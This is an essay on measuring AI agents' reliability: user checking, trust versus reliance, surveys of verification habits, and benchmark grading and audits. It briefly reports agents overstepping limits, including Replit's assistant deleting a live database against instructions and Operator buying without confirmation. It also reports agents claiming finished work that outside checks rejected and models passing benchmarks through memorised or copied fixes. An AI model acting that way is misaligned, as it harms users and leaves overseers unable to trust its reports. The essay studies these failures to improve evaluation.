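# Measuring the Reliability of AI Agents When Users Check Their Work and Trust Them Unequally

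## What reliability means when a person checks the work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and hands over a result or takes an action. Its tools let it run code, open files, query a database or send a message. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses a working one: "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions".

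People usually describe how good an agent is by its completion rate, the share of tasks that a test script, a human grader, another AI model or the user counts as finished successfully. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) calls average success rates the dominant way of evaluating agents, but argues that they hide what the failures are like, so that a formatting slip and a deleted file count the same. Even when an agent succeeds on nine tasks in ten, the user still has to find out whether a particular result is one of the nine. Checking takes time, which the completion rate leaves out, and users still miss some mistakes.

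### One task from start to finish

In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on what it means for AI to save time, independent researcher Lijo (2026) gives the example of an analyst who needs a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings.

The analyst first tells the agent which companies, quarter and figures to cover, then waits for a draft. The analyst checks the draft by comparing it with the filings line by line. If a figure is wrong, the analyst repairs it by correcting it, asking the agent again or redoing that part by hand. Then someone uses the brief.

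Checking, or verification, is whatever a person does to find out whether the agent's work is right before using it. The checking cost is the time and effort this takes, excluding repairs. A flawless draft needs no repairs, but it still takes time to check because the analyst can't know it is flawless until the checking is done. A faster agent shortens the wait for the draft but not the hour the analyst spends checking it against the filings.

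An escaped error is one that is still in the work when somebody uses it. Under Lijo's test, an error is anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing software test or an invented citation. The harm from an escaped error comes later and often falls on somebody else, so it is easy to leave out of the calculation.

### Two analysts, one draft

Lijo gives this brief to two analysts who use the same AI model. The work takes 90 minutes by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes.

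On time alone, the quick analyst did better, saving 84 minutes to the careful analyst's 56. If both spent equally long instructing the agent and waiting for it, the 28-minute difference is the time that a proper check and two repairs took.

The agent gave both analysts a draft with the same two mistakes. A judge measuring the completion rate counts two finished briefs and records two successes, while a judge who compares the agent's drafts with the filings records two failures. Neither method distinguishes the analysts, because the difference between them arose after the agent had stopped working. Grading the final briefs is better, because the careful analyst passes and the quick one fails, but it scores the analyst and the agent together and still leaves out the 28 minutes.

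Lijo uses "stopwatch view" for the idea that time saved is whatever the clock records. He argues for a ledger view, which compares working with the agent to working without it and follows each until somebody uses the result. On the ledger, he says, the quick analyst has saved nothing yet and has only run up a debt. This is slightly overstated. If nobody ever uses the brief, the quick analyst really was quicker. If someone later corrects both figures in ten minutes, the quick analyst is still ahead of the careful one. If a board acts on a wrong profit margin, 28 minutes of checking would have been well worth it. The example is invented, so it is no evidence of how often analysts behave in either way. It does show that the same six minutes can be well spent or a serious mistake, and that nobody can tell which from the clock.

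The quick analyst can't tell either, because they don't know the two wrong figures are there. Counting escaped errors takes an audit, an independent check of the finished work by someone who doesn't know whether an agent helped produce it. Lijo wants auditors to check handmade briefs as well, because a person working for 90 minutes can also copy a figure from the wrong column, and only the errors beyond that human rate count against using the agent. He admits that auditors miss errors too, so an audit gives a better count of escaped errors but not an exact one.

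### Trust and reliance

The quick analyst may have stopped after six minutes because the draft looked sound and the analyst believed it, or may have had doubts but needed to get to a meeting. Lijo points out elsewhere in the essay that a worker with an accurate view of the agent and little at stake would also check little. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, but the state of mind differs, and researchers have separate words for the behaviour and the state of mind.

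The usual source for the distinction between trust and reliance is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written when automation mostly meant autopilots and plant controllers. It treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or someone else will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

Trust is easier to measure when defined narrowly as a user's belief about how likely the agent is to be right on a given task. Such a belief can be expressed as a percentage and compared with the agent's track record. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies that measured trust in much this way, by asking people how confident they were in an AI system's accuracy on an individual question. Lee and See would place this belief one step before trust, which they treat as an attitude. In their scheme,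 beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is then what the user does with the output, whether that is accepting, checking, correcting or discarding it.

A user's trust in an agent is calibrated when it matches the agent's observed success rate on the kind of task in question. If 90% of an agent's briefs are right, a user who expects 99% to be right over-trusts the agent, and a user who expects 50% under-trusts it. The kind of task matters because the same agent may copy revenue figures almost perfectly but often get profit margins wrong. A single level of trust would then be too low for the revenue figures and too high for the margins.

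Lee and See describe an older case of each mistake. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See say that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Time, effort and workload also affect how much people rely on an agent, so a questionnaire about trust cannot by itself show how they use it.

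A developer who doubts the code an agent has written, but has a release due in an hour, might accept it anyway. Trust is then low, but reliance is complete. Situations like this may be common. Sonar (2026), a company that sells code-review software and so has an interest in the answer, surveyed over 1,100 developers. It reported that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, while only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded code). These answers can be consistent, since a developer with slight doubts might sensibly check everything except trivial changes. Still, many developers who have doubts evidently commit some code unchecked.

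People can rely on AI systems for social reasons as well as for lack of time. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated teaching assistants and instructors as more credible than AI systems but still relied more on the AI systems. The researchers attributed this to social barriers to asking a person.

An accountant who has used an agent for months and hardly ever caught it in an error may still check the accounts it prepares, because the accountant must sign them and is then responsible for any mistake. This accountant has high trust in the agent but relies on it cautiously. Lijo's essay was produced in a similar way. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave him substantial help with the literature search, the code, the checking of cited numbers and the drafting, and he states in a closing note that he reviewed all of it and is responsible for it. The note doesn't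 show how much he trusted the model, since he would have owed his readers that review in any case.

The number of drafts a user accepts is a poor measure of trust, and a trust score is a poor measure of how much the user checks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers, selected from 729 search results, with experiments that directly measured whether people relied on AI advice when it was right and declined it when it was wrong. In the review, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Both terms describe what a person does with one piece of advice, whereas over-trust and under-trust describe a belief about the agent's general record. A user who correctly believes that one brief in ten is wrong has perfectly calibrated trust, but can still over-rely by accepting a wrong brief, because they can't tell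 from the error rate which brief is wrong.

The distinction also affects what would help. An over-trusting user needs to see the agent's real record. The developer with an hour left already doubts the code, so another warning adds nothing, but a quicker way to check might help. Warnings can even do harm. According to research reviewed in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), lowering people's trust may lead them to avoid a system altogether without improving their decisions about when to use it.

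### When a person reviews the work first, and when nobody does

The discussion so far assumes that a person reviews the work before it takes effect, but often nobody does. For example, a customer-service agent may issue a refund without anyone checking it first. Rabanser and colleagues call the arrangement with a reviewer "augmentation" and the one without a reviewer "automation". They argue that the demands on reliability should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may, they say, be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

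In the two-analysts example, suppose the agent drafts 100 briefs and gets 90 right. An analyst who spends 34 minutes on each, including repairs, needs about 57 hours, compared with 150 hours to write them all by hand. If the analyst catches every error, no wrong briefs go out. Real checks miss some errors, but an analyst who catches eight of the ten wrong briefs lets only two through. Without a check, all ten go out, although the agent's accuracy is still 90%.

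The 90% agent may be suitable for reviewed work, but only if checking a brief takes less time than writing one. For unreviewed work, it matters a good deal whether the agent's failures are predictable. If an agent always fails on foreign filings and nowhere else, its owner can avoid giving it foreign filings. The owner can't do this when failures could occur on any filing, because there is no way to know which ones to withhold.

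How bad the failures are matters as much as how many there are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each with 80% accuracy. One sometimes misnames a folder, which takes a few seconds to fix. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. A reviewer can reject a proposed deletion, but if nobody checks it first, the mistake may be impossible to repair.

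Their real examples are of this kind. The AI assistant of the coding platform Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Air Canada's chatbot, which only answered questions, told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline then refused him the discount. The airline argued before a British Columbia tribunal that he should have checked the answer through other channels, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages.

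Whether an agent's work is reviewed depends on how people deploy it. Anthropic looked at almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents running on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common on harder work, falling from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. "In the loop" is a loose condition that would include the quick analyst, who was involved for six minutes. The figures cover one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic can't see any review its customers do afterwards.

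Some supervision falls between the two arrangements. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. A person who works this way sees each action only after it has taken effect, and can stop the next one. That is enough when the action can be undone, such as an edit to a file with a saved earlier version, but it is too late for an email that has already gone to the customer.

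## What surveys say about finished tasks and checking

Anthropic can count approvals and interruptions in its own software, but it can't see whether a customer reads the finished work. Companies usually find out by asking people, and many did so in 2026. Their results seem to contradict each other. The share of people who check an AI system's output is 8% in one survey and 99% in another. Surveys of how often agents finish their tasks are rarer, and the most detailed one leaves many questions unanswered.

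### First Page Sage's panel

In April 2026 the marketing firm First Page Sage published a report on people who use AI agents. According to Digital Applied's *AI Agent Task Completion in 2026* (2026), the firm surveyed 8,128 users and had 487 of them do complex, multi-step tasks with an agent. The agents completed 75.3% of the tasks on average. Devin, an agent that writes software, had the highest rate, at 86%. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, completed 81%, OpenAI's agents 73%, Replit's 69% and Perplexity Computer 65%. Digital Applied, a consultancy that sells evaluations of agents, warns that the data come from one firm and that nobody has independently peer-reviewed them. The introduction to *AI Agent Task Completion in 2026* attributes the 75.3% to all 8,128 users, although only 487 did the tasks.

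Digital Applied doesn't say who decided whether a task had succeeded, and the meaning of the 75.3% depends on that. If First Page Sage's staff compared each result with a known answer, the figure roughly measures accuracy. If the users decided, it is the share of results they accepted, including any with mistakes they didn't notice. If one in ten accepted results contained such a mistake, the agents would have done about 68% of the tasks correctly, rather than the recorded 75.3%.

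The same doubt applies to the panel's most favorable figure, that only 18% of successful tasks needed any follow-up from the user. Out of every 100 tasks, about 62 succeeded without a follow-up, 13 or 14 succeeded after one, and 25 failed. We know only that nobody corrected those 62 results, though Digital Applied takes them to have needed no correction. An analyst who reads a draft, likes it and sends it off doesn't follow up, whether or not the figures in it are right.

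The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Average user satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, ranged from 8.3 for looking up information to 5.8 for generating something new. Travel planning and single-vendor comparisons had the highest success rate, 87%, so a test with more travel planning would probably have given the same agents a higher mean. It is unclear whether every agent got the same tasks. If they did, Devin may have been tested on travel planning, which it wasn't built for. If each agent got tasks suited to its purpose, the 86% and 65% scores come from different tasks and can't be compared directly.

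The dates are also odd. Digital Applied describes a "rolling three-month panel" that ran from 14 January 2025 to 2 April 2026, which is more than 14 months. Each user may have stayed for three months before being replaced, or 2025 may be a slip for 2026, in which case the panel lasted 11 weeks. The difference matters because agents change quickly. Devin had a major update in April 2025, so over the longer period some users may have tested the old version and others the new one. The 86% would then mix results from both versions and not describe either.

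The unweighted mean of the five published rates is 74.8%, half a point below the reported mean. Rounding could explain the gap only if First Page Sage had rounded almost every rate down by nearly half a point. More likely, the agents with higher rates did more of the tasks.

If First Page Sage split the 487 users evenly, about 97 to an agent, and each user did one task, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points either way for Devin's 86% and 9 or 10 points for Perplexity's 65%. Digital Applied doesn't report how the users were split or how many tasks each one did. Under these assumptions, the 21-point gap between Devin and Perplexity would have a margin of about 12 points, so it is probably not due to chance alone. The 4-point gap between OpenAI's agents and Replit's would have a margin of about 13 points, so it gives buyers no good reason to choose one over the other. A larger sample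 would shrink these margins, which cover only sampling error, but would not correct for a lenient judge.

First Page Sage also reported that agents cut task time by an average of 66.8%. Planning a trip took 9.2 minutes with an agent and 38.5 minutes without one. Digital Applied doesn't say whether the 9.2 minutes include checking that the flights exist and the prices are right. If they don't, half an hour of checking would bring the total to 39.2 minutes, slightly longer than planning the trip without an agent.

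### Trusting an agent less than a search

First Page Sage also asked its users whether they trusted an agent's results or manual search results more. More users trusted manual search (54%) than the agent (34%), and 13% trusted both equally. The gap was 20 points overall and 37 points among technically sophisticated users. Digital Applied calls this a "trust paradox" because agents finish three in four tasks, yet most users still prefer to search for themselves.

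A user's trust in an agent can match its record even if they prefer to search for themselves. They may correctly believe that the agent is right 75% of the time, but think their own searches are right 90% of the time. First Page Sage asked for a ranking, which can't show whether people trust agents more or less than the agents deserve.

First Page Sage blames hallucinations (statements the AI made up) and weak citations. OpenClaw cited a median of seven sources per task, compared with two for Devin and for OpenAI's agents. The explanation is plausible, but Digital Applied gives no trust figures for individual agents, so we can't tell whether OpenClaw's users trusted it more than Devin's users trusted Devin.

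Other companies have asked users of AI search tools nearly the same question. Chain Store Age reported a survey by a company called Ethical, in which 43.3% trusted traditional search engines more, 20.5% trusted AI tools more and 36.2% trusted both equally. Clear Spark Digital (2026), a publicity firm that surveyed 2,127 US adults, announced that about 68% trusted AI search results at least as much as Google's.

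The findings "54% trust search more" and "68% trust AI as much or more" differ partly because the companies grouped people who trust both equally in different ways. When they are grouped the same way, the share who trust the AI tool at least as much as search is 47% in First Page Sage's panel, 57% in Ethical's survey and 68% in Clear Spark's, which still leaves a gap of 21 points. Some of that gap may exist because an agent working through a long task has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot answering one question, but the three companies also recruited different people.

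### How many people check

Most of the surveys about checking come from companies with something to sell. Cawley (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, covers a survey for O'Reilly, which sells training. *AI chatbots* (2026) is by F-Secure, a security company, and *The UK's AI policies are stronger than its verification habits* is by Glean, which sells workplace AI. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* describes research by GWI, which sells survey data. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster* covers a survey by UnlikelyAI, which advertises AI that users can "fully trust". Exploding Topics' *The AI Trust Gap* is about AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results.

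None of this makes the numbers false, but O'Reilly and UnlikelyAI, which both used the polling firm Censuswide, each got roughly the findings that would help its business. O'Reilly sells training, so it gains from finding that workers are careless, while UnlikelyAI sells trustworthy AI and gains from finding that workers spend half their time checking.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said they do | Share |
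|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Topics | People asked about AI Overviews | Always check the sources | 8% |
| Clear Spark Digital | AI users among 2,127 US adults | Always verify the information | 17.4% |
| O'Reilly, in Cawley | 2,000 UK workers | Verify before proceeding | 24% |
| GWI, in ITPro | UK business leaders | Verify most of the time | 29% |
| F-Secure | Chatbot users among 1,500 people in the US and UK | Regularly check | 29.9% |
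| Glean | AI users among 1,500 UK digital workers | Sometimes ship work they haven't fully checked | 37% |
| UnlikelyAI, in Onrec | 1,000 UK business decision-makers | Spend at least some time checking each week | 99% |

Differences in wording explain much of the spread. In Clear Spark's survey, 17.4% of AI users always verify, about 12% rarely or never do, and some 70% fall in between. The same data could be reported as nearly nine in ten people checking at least sometimes. UnlikelyAI counted even a quick sense check, so a worker who checks one answer and uses the next twenty unchecked would be included in its 99% but not in O'Reilly's 24%.

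F-Secure's survey found that 35.5% of users rarely or never check, about three times Clear Spark's figure, but F-Secure describes the question as being about answers that sound confident. About 70% of users said they check only sometimes, rarely or never, yet only 30.9% said they had relied on an answer without checking it. Anyone who checks only sometimes has presumably used some answers unchecked, so the second figure should be much closer to 70%. F-Secure reports the 30.9% among a set of risky behaviours, such as sharing an answer before verifying it, and people may find it easier to describe a lax habit in general terms than to admit a particular lapse.

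If so, Glean's 37% is probably too low. Taken at face value, it means that 63% of AI users in a sample of British digital workers always fully check AI-assisted work before shipping it. That is hard to reconcile with O'Reilly's 24%, or with *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust* (Desmarais, 2025), which reported that most employees admit to not fact-checking AI results before using them at work.

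People also disagree about what counts as checking. In GWI's survey, 29% of leaders verified most of the time, 31% did so occasionally, and another 36% cross-checked with a different AI tool. These shares total 96%, so each leader seems to have picked one answer, and some of the 36% may check everything they use. The careful group is 29%, or closer to 65% if asking a second AI system counts as checking. Among Clear Spark's AI users, 72% check with Google, 46% look at the sources the tool cites, and 41% ask the same tool follow-up questions. F-Secure points out that asking the same model again can make a user more confident without making the answer more accurate, because the model is liable to fail in the same way twice.

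The figures in the table all count people, but the share of answers that get checked would be more useful. That share is probably lower than the figures suggest, because only 14% of Clear Spark's daily users always verify, compared with 17.4% of all its AI users, and daily users receive far more of the answers.

SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight* reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work, run by the outsourcing company Connext Global. In that survey, 96% said they do follow-up work on what AI produces. First Page Sage found follow-up in only 18% of successful tasks. Connext counted people who ever follow up, whereas First Page Sage counted tasks, so both figures can be right if nearly everyone follows up on about one successful task in five.

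Connext's headline figure is the 17% of respondents who said AI can run on its own with minimal human involvement. Clear Spark's survey has a similar figure, but its 17.4% are the users who always verify, the most careful group in its sample, while Connext's 17% are the most relaxed group in its own. Connext also asked for an opinion about what makes AI reliable, and a person can favour oversight without doing any. Of all its respondents, 35% chose AI with light review and another 35% chose AI with dedicated human oversight.

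### Time saved and time spent on rework

Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) summarises a survey by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. Most people reported that AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but nearly 40% of the saved time went on rework, such as rewriting, fact-checking and correcting errors. Someone who saves five hours therefore spends almost two of them on rework and is still about three hours ahead. The 40% figure doesn't show how long checking alone takes, because it combines the time spent finding errors with the time spent fixing them.

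Glean got nearly the same number from a different measure. The UK workers it surveyed spent 38% of their AI-related time supplying context, reviewing outputs, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, and 36% using AI to produce the work itself. Managers and other decision-makers in UnlikelyAI's survey estimated that employees spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes verifying, checking or redoing what it produces. These respondents were guessing how other people spend their time, and their figures also combine checking with fixing.

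Estimates of the time saved differ even more. Workers in Glean's survey claimed to save about 12 hours a week. Sandle's *UK workers spend nearly £1 billion of their own money on AI* reports a Deloitte survey of some 25,000 UK workers in which the average saving was 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as much. The samples partly explain the gap. Glean surveyed digital workers, 90% of whom use AI at work, while fewer than a quarter of the workers Deloitte surveyed use it daily. Neither source reports whether workers had already subtracted the time they spent checking, so it isn't safe to subtract Workday's 40% from either figure.

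One person's use of AI may also take up other people's time. Head Topics' *UK Workers Spend Seven Hours Weekly Correcting AI Errors* reports that, in a survey of 2,000 UK workers for Arden University, employees spent an average of nearly seven hours a week correcting or redoing colleagues' AI-generated work. Compared with Deloitte's 70 minutes, this would mean British workers lose six times as much time to their colleagues' AI use as they gain from their own. That is hard to believe, and the seven hours may be an average only among the almost half who had corrected such work. In the same survey, 84% of AI users said the technology saves them time overall. They may well be right about their own time, but Vitaly Klopot of Arden University noted that a quick draft that saves one person time can take up hours of colleagues' time.

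### Surveys of agents and surveys of chatbots

Few of these surveys were about agents. Clear Spark, F-Secure, Ethical and Exploding Topics asked about chatbots and AI search, and the workplace surveys were mostly about AI tools in general. Connext asked about AI at work, and many respondents probably had a chatbot in mind, though SalesTechStar's article treats Connext's 17% as a sign that workplaces don't yet trust "agentic autonomy".

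Checking habits formed with chatbots may not carry over to agents. A user can look up a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may deliver forty figures or a thousand lines of code, or may already have sent an email. In F-Secure's survey, only 19.2% of chatbot users gave the time it takes as a reason for not checking, compared with 37.5% who had no reliable source to check against and 34.4% who thought the answer seemed good enough. Time would presumably be a more common reason if they had to check a thousand lines of code.

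The figures about agents suggest more caution than First Page Sage's completion rate does. EY (2026) found that only 14% of its UK respondents would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous, agent-led systems. Ada, which published *24% of consumers report achieving full resolution from an AI agent* (2026), sells customer-service agents and so has no reason to play down their success. Its 24% counts consumers who judged that an agent had fully resolved a problem without human help, while First Page Sage's 75.3% counts test tasks, some of which needed the user's help. A consumer disputing a bill also has a harder task than a panel member planning a trip, and can better tell whether it succeeded.

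### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers far more people than any of these surveys. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking a fixed list of questions and adding its own follow-up questions. Claude then sorted the answers into categories. One interview could count towards several concerns, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average.

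The most common concern was unreliability, which 26.7% raised. This category covers hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and verification so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using AI. Anthropic doesn't report verification separately, so the 26.7% doesn't show how many people find checking a burden. Some complaints about checking may also have been counted under other concerns. Anthropic illustrates misinformation, a separate concern, with one American's remark that an assistant which is often wrong creates "a permanent 'fact-check tax'".

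With so many interviews, the sampling error on 26.7% is only about 0.3 points, but that precision counts for little because participants chose to take part. They were active Claude users who found AI useful enough to keep using, so the sample mostly missed people who had given up on AI because it made mistakes. The question also matters. Anthropic's interviewer first asked what people wanted from AI and then whether it could be developed in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". That wording prompts people to think about the future of society, so it is a little surprising that so many complained about wrong answers. Somebody who checks everything might easily have talked about jobs or surveillance instead.

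Anthropic also searched the same interviews in full for people who said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions. This second count was higher, at 37%, and 29% spoke from experience and not just from worry. About another 18% described illusory productivity gains, nearly all from experience, though this group includes people whose employers expected more of them as well as people who lost time to checking. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time.

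### Errors that nobody can report

Surveys are a good way to learn what people believe and what annoys them. For example, F-Secure found that 89.5% of chatbot users consider checking to be fully or mostly their own responsibility, and users are the best authority on their own opinions. A company that asks similar people the same question every year can also see whether habits are changing, even if each year's figure is wrong.

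Surveys are a poor way to count mistakes. In O'Reilly's survey, 39% of workers said they had acted on a wrong answer. In GWI's survey, 56% of leaders said they had made a major decision on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Both figures leave out everyone who acted on a wrong answer and never found out. They may also make careful people look worse off, because people who check more answers find more errors to report. The analyst who approved a brief in six minutes would tell a pollster that the agent had finished the task, saved 84 minutes and made no mistakes. People can also misjudge time, as some developers have misjudged their own speed.

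Records of people's actions avoid some of these problems. Amplifying examined 230 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code project) that agents had written and significant projects had accepted in May and early June 2026. The records showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them, with a standard margin of error of about 6 points. That figure doesn't depend on developers remembering or admitting what they did. But a developer can read an agent's code and accept it without leaving a record of the review, or click "approve" without reading the code.

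## How benchmarks decide that a task is complete

First Page Sage's 75.3% is hard to interpret because it isn't clear who decided that a task had succeeded. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. They avoid this problem because their builders specify what counts as success before any agent runs, and the same rule applies to every agent.

An agent's claim to have finished is a poor test of whether a task is complete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

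A benchmark gives the agent a task and an environment to do it in, such as a database or the web. A grader, usually a program, then judges the result, and the score is the share of tasks passed. Published scores rarely come with a description of the grader, even though a different grader can give the same runs a very different score.

### A database and an answer key

*τ-bench* tests customer-service agents in an invented shop and airline. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built it at Sierra, a company that sells such agents. An AI model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing orders.

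In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she will take whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one a correct run would leave, in which the only change is the return of the bottle. It also searches the agent's messages for both amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives a 1 or a 0, and the grader multiplies them, so an agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one amount scores 0.

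An agent that says "about $54" also fails, though few customers would complain. An agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for general assistants, contains 466 questions, each with one short correct answer. One question asks how many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne patients, according to a US government website, and the answer is 90. The agent can search the web, read files or run code. There is no database to compare, so the grader compares the agent's final answer with the key, allowing for small differences in format. Another question asks for a number of minutes with commas as thousands separators, but the answer in the key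 is "5876", so an agent that follows the instruction passes only if the grader ignores the comma.

GAIA doesn't grade how an agent reaches its answer. An agent that finds the trial and reads off the number gets the same grade as one that guesses 90. Mialon and colleagues didn't grade the method because several methods can lead to the right answer and they saw no simple way to grade them.

Neither benchmark's grader would work for the other. If tau-bench's grader checked only the agent's last message, an agent could pass just by claiming to have returned the bottle. Every agent would pass GAIA, including one that never answered, if its grader checked only for unwanted changes to a database.

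Something close to the second case happens on tau-bench. Some of its customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but refusing and ignoring the customer both leave the database unchanged. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, passed about 35% of the airline tasks. The GPT-4o agent was still better, because an agent that does nothing never gives a refund to a customer who is owed one.

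### Mistakes in the answer key

Some grades are also wrong because people make mistakes when writing the answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues, citing an earlier check by Cuadron and colleagues, report that 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks contain errors, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. If the key were wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%, and an agent could score higher only by matching the key's errors.

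Rabanser and colleagues tested their models on the full set and on the 26 sound tasks. Every model was more accurate on the sound tasks, and the models' stated confidence also matched their results better. An agent that reports high confidence and does the right thing will look overconfident if an error in the answer key causes it to be marked wrong.

AI models can help find such errors. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the full record of a failed run, together with the policy and the answer key. The model checks whether the agent broke a written rule and whether it reasonably followed the customer's instructions. If the agent did nothing wrong, the fault may lie in the benchmark. The procedure skips runs that passed, so it cannot find bad work that the grader accepted.

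Mialon and colleagues checked GAIA's questions for ambiguity before publishing them. Two more people answered each question independently, and only 68% of the questions were good as first written. The researchers corrected or removed the rest but still expect some ambiguities to remain.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in real software projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it, and it writes a change to the code, called a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the other already passed and should still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers screened for unfair tests.

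The screening missed many faulty problems. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.

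The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble solving them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share is at least that high, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated only 5% to 10%. Because OpenAI started from o3's failures, it was also more likely to find tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code. An AI developer gains more from finding tests that reject good code.

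If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only slightly above the 80.9% that the best models had reached. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it knew about a parameter the hidden tests required because it knew the project's release notes. All the models OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which they must have seen in training, so some of the progress on SWE-bench Verified came from memorization.

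OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, and then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

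This audit also looked for weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the researcher and agents. Weak tests are a bigger risk to users than overly strict ones, because they pass code that doesn't work, while strict tests make an agent look worse than it is.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit of the whole benchmark, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks can't be solved as written. This may be consistent with OpenAI's audit, whose figures fall to between 23% and 25% without the tasks whose main problem was weak tests.

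The best models had nevertheless reached 80.3% on the public tasks, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks could never be passed. Weak tests explain part of this score, and copying may explain another part. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took fixes from the projects' own histories.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

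Even sound tests check only what the code does when it runs. Maintainers also care whether they can read the code and whether it will break something else. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers' judgements differed from the test results. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers weren't told which patches were AI-written. The automatic tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed the other 31, which METR included to see whether the tests were rejecting good code.

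The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the best result anyone could expect and measures the agents against it, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' scores from the maintainers were on average 24 points lower than their scores from the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

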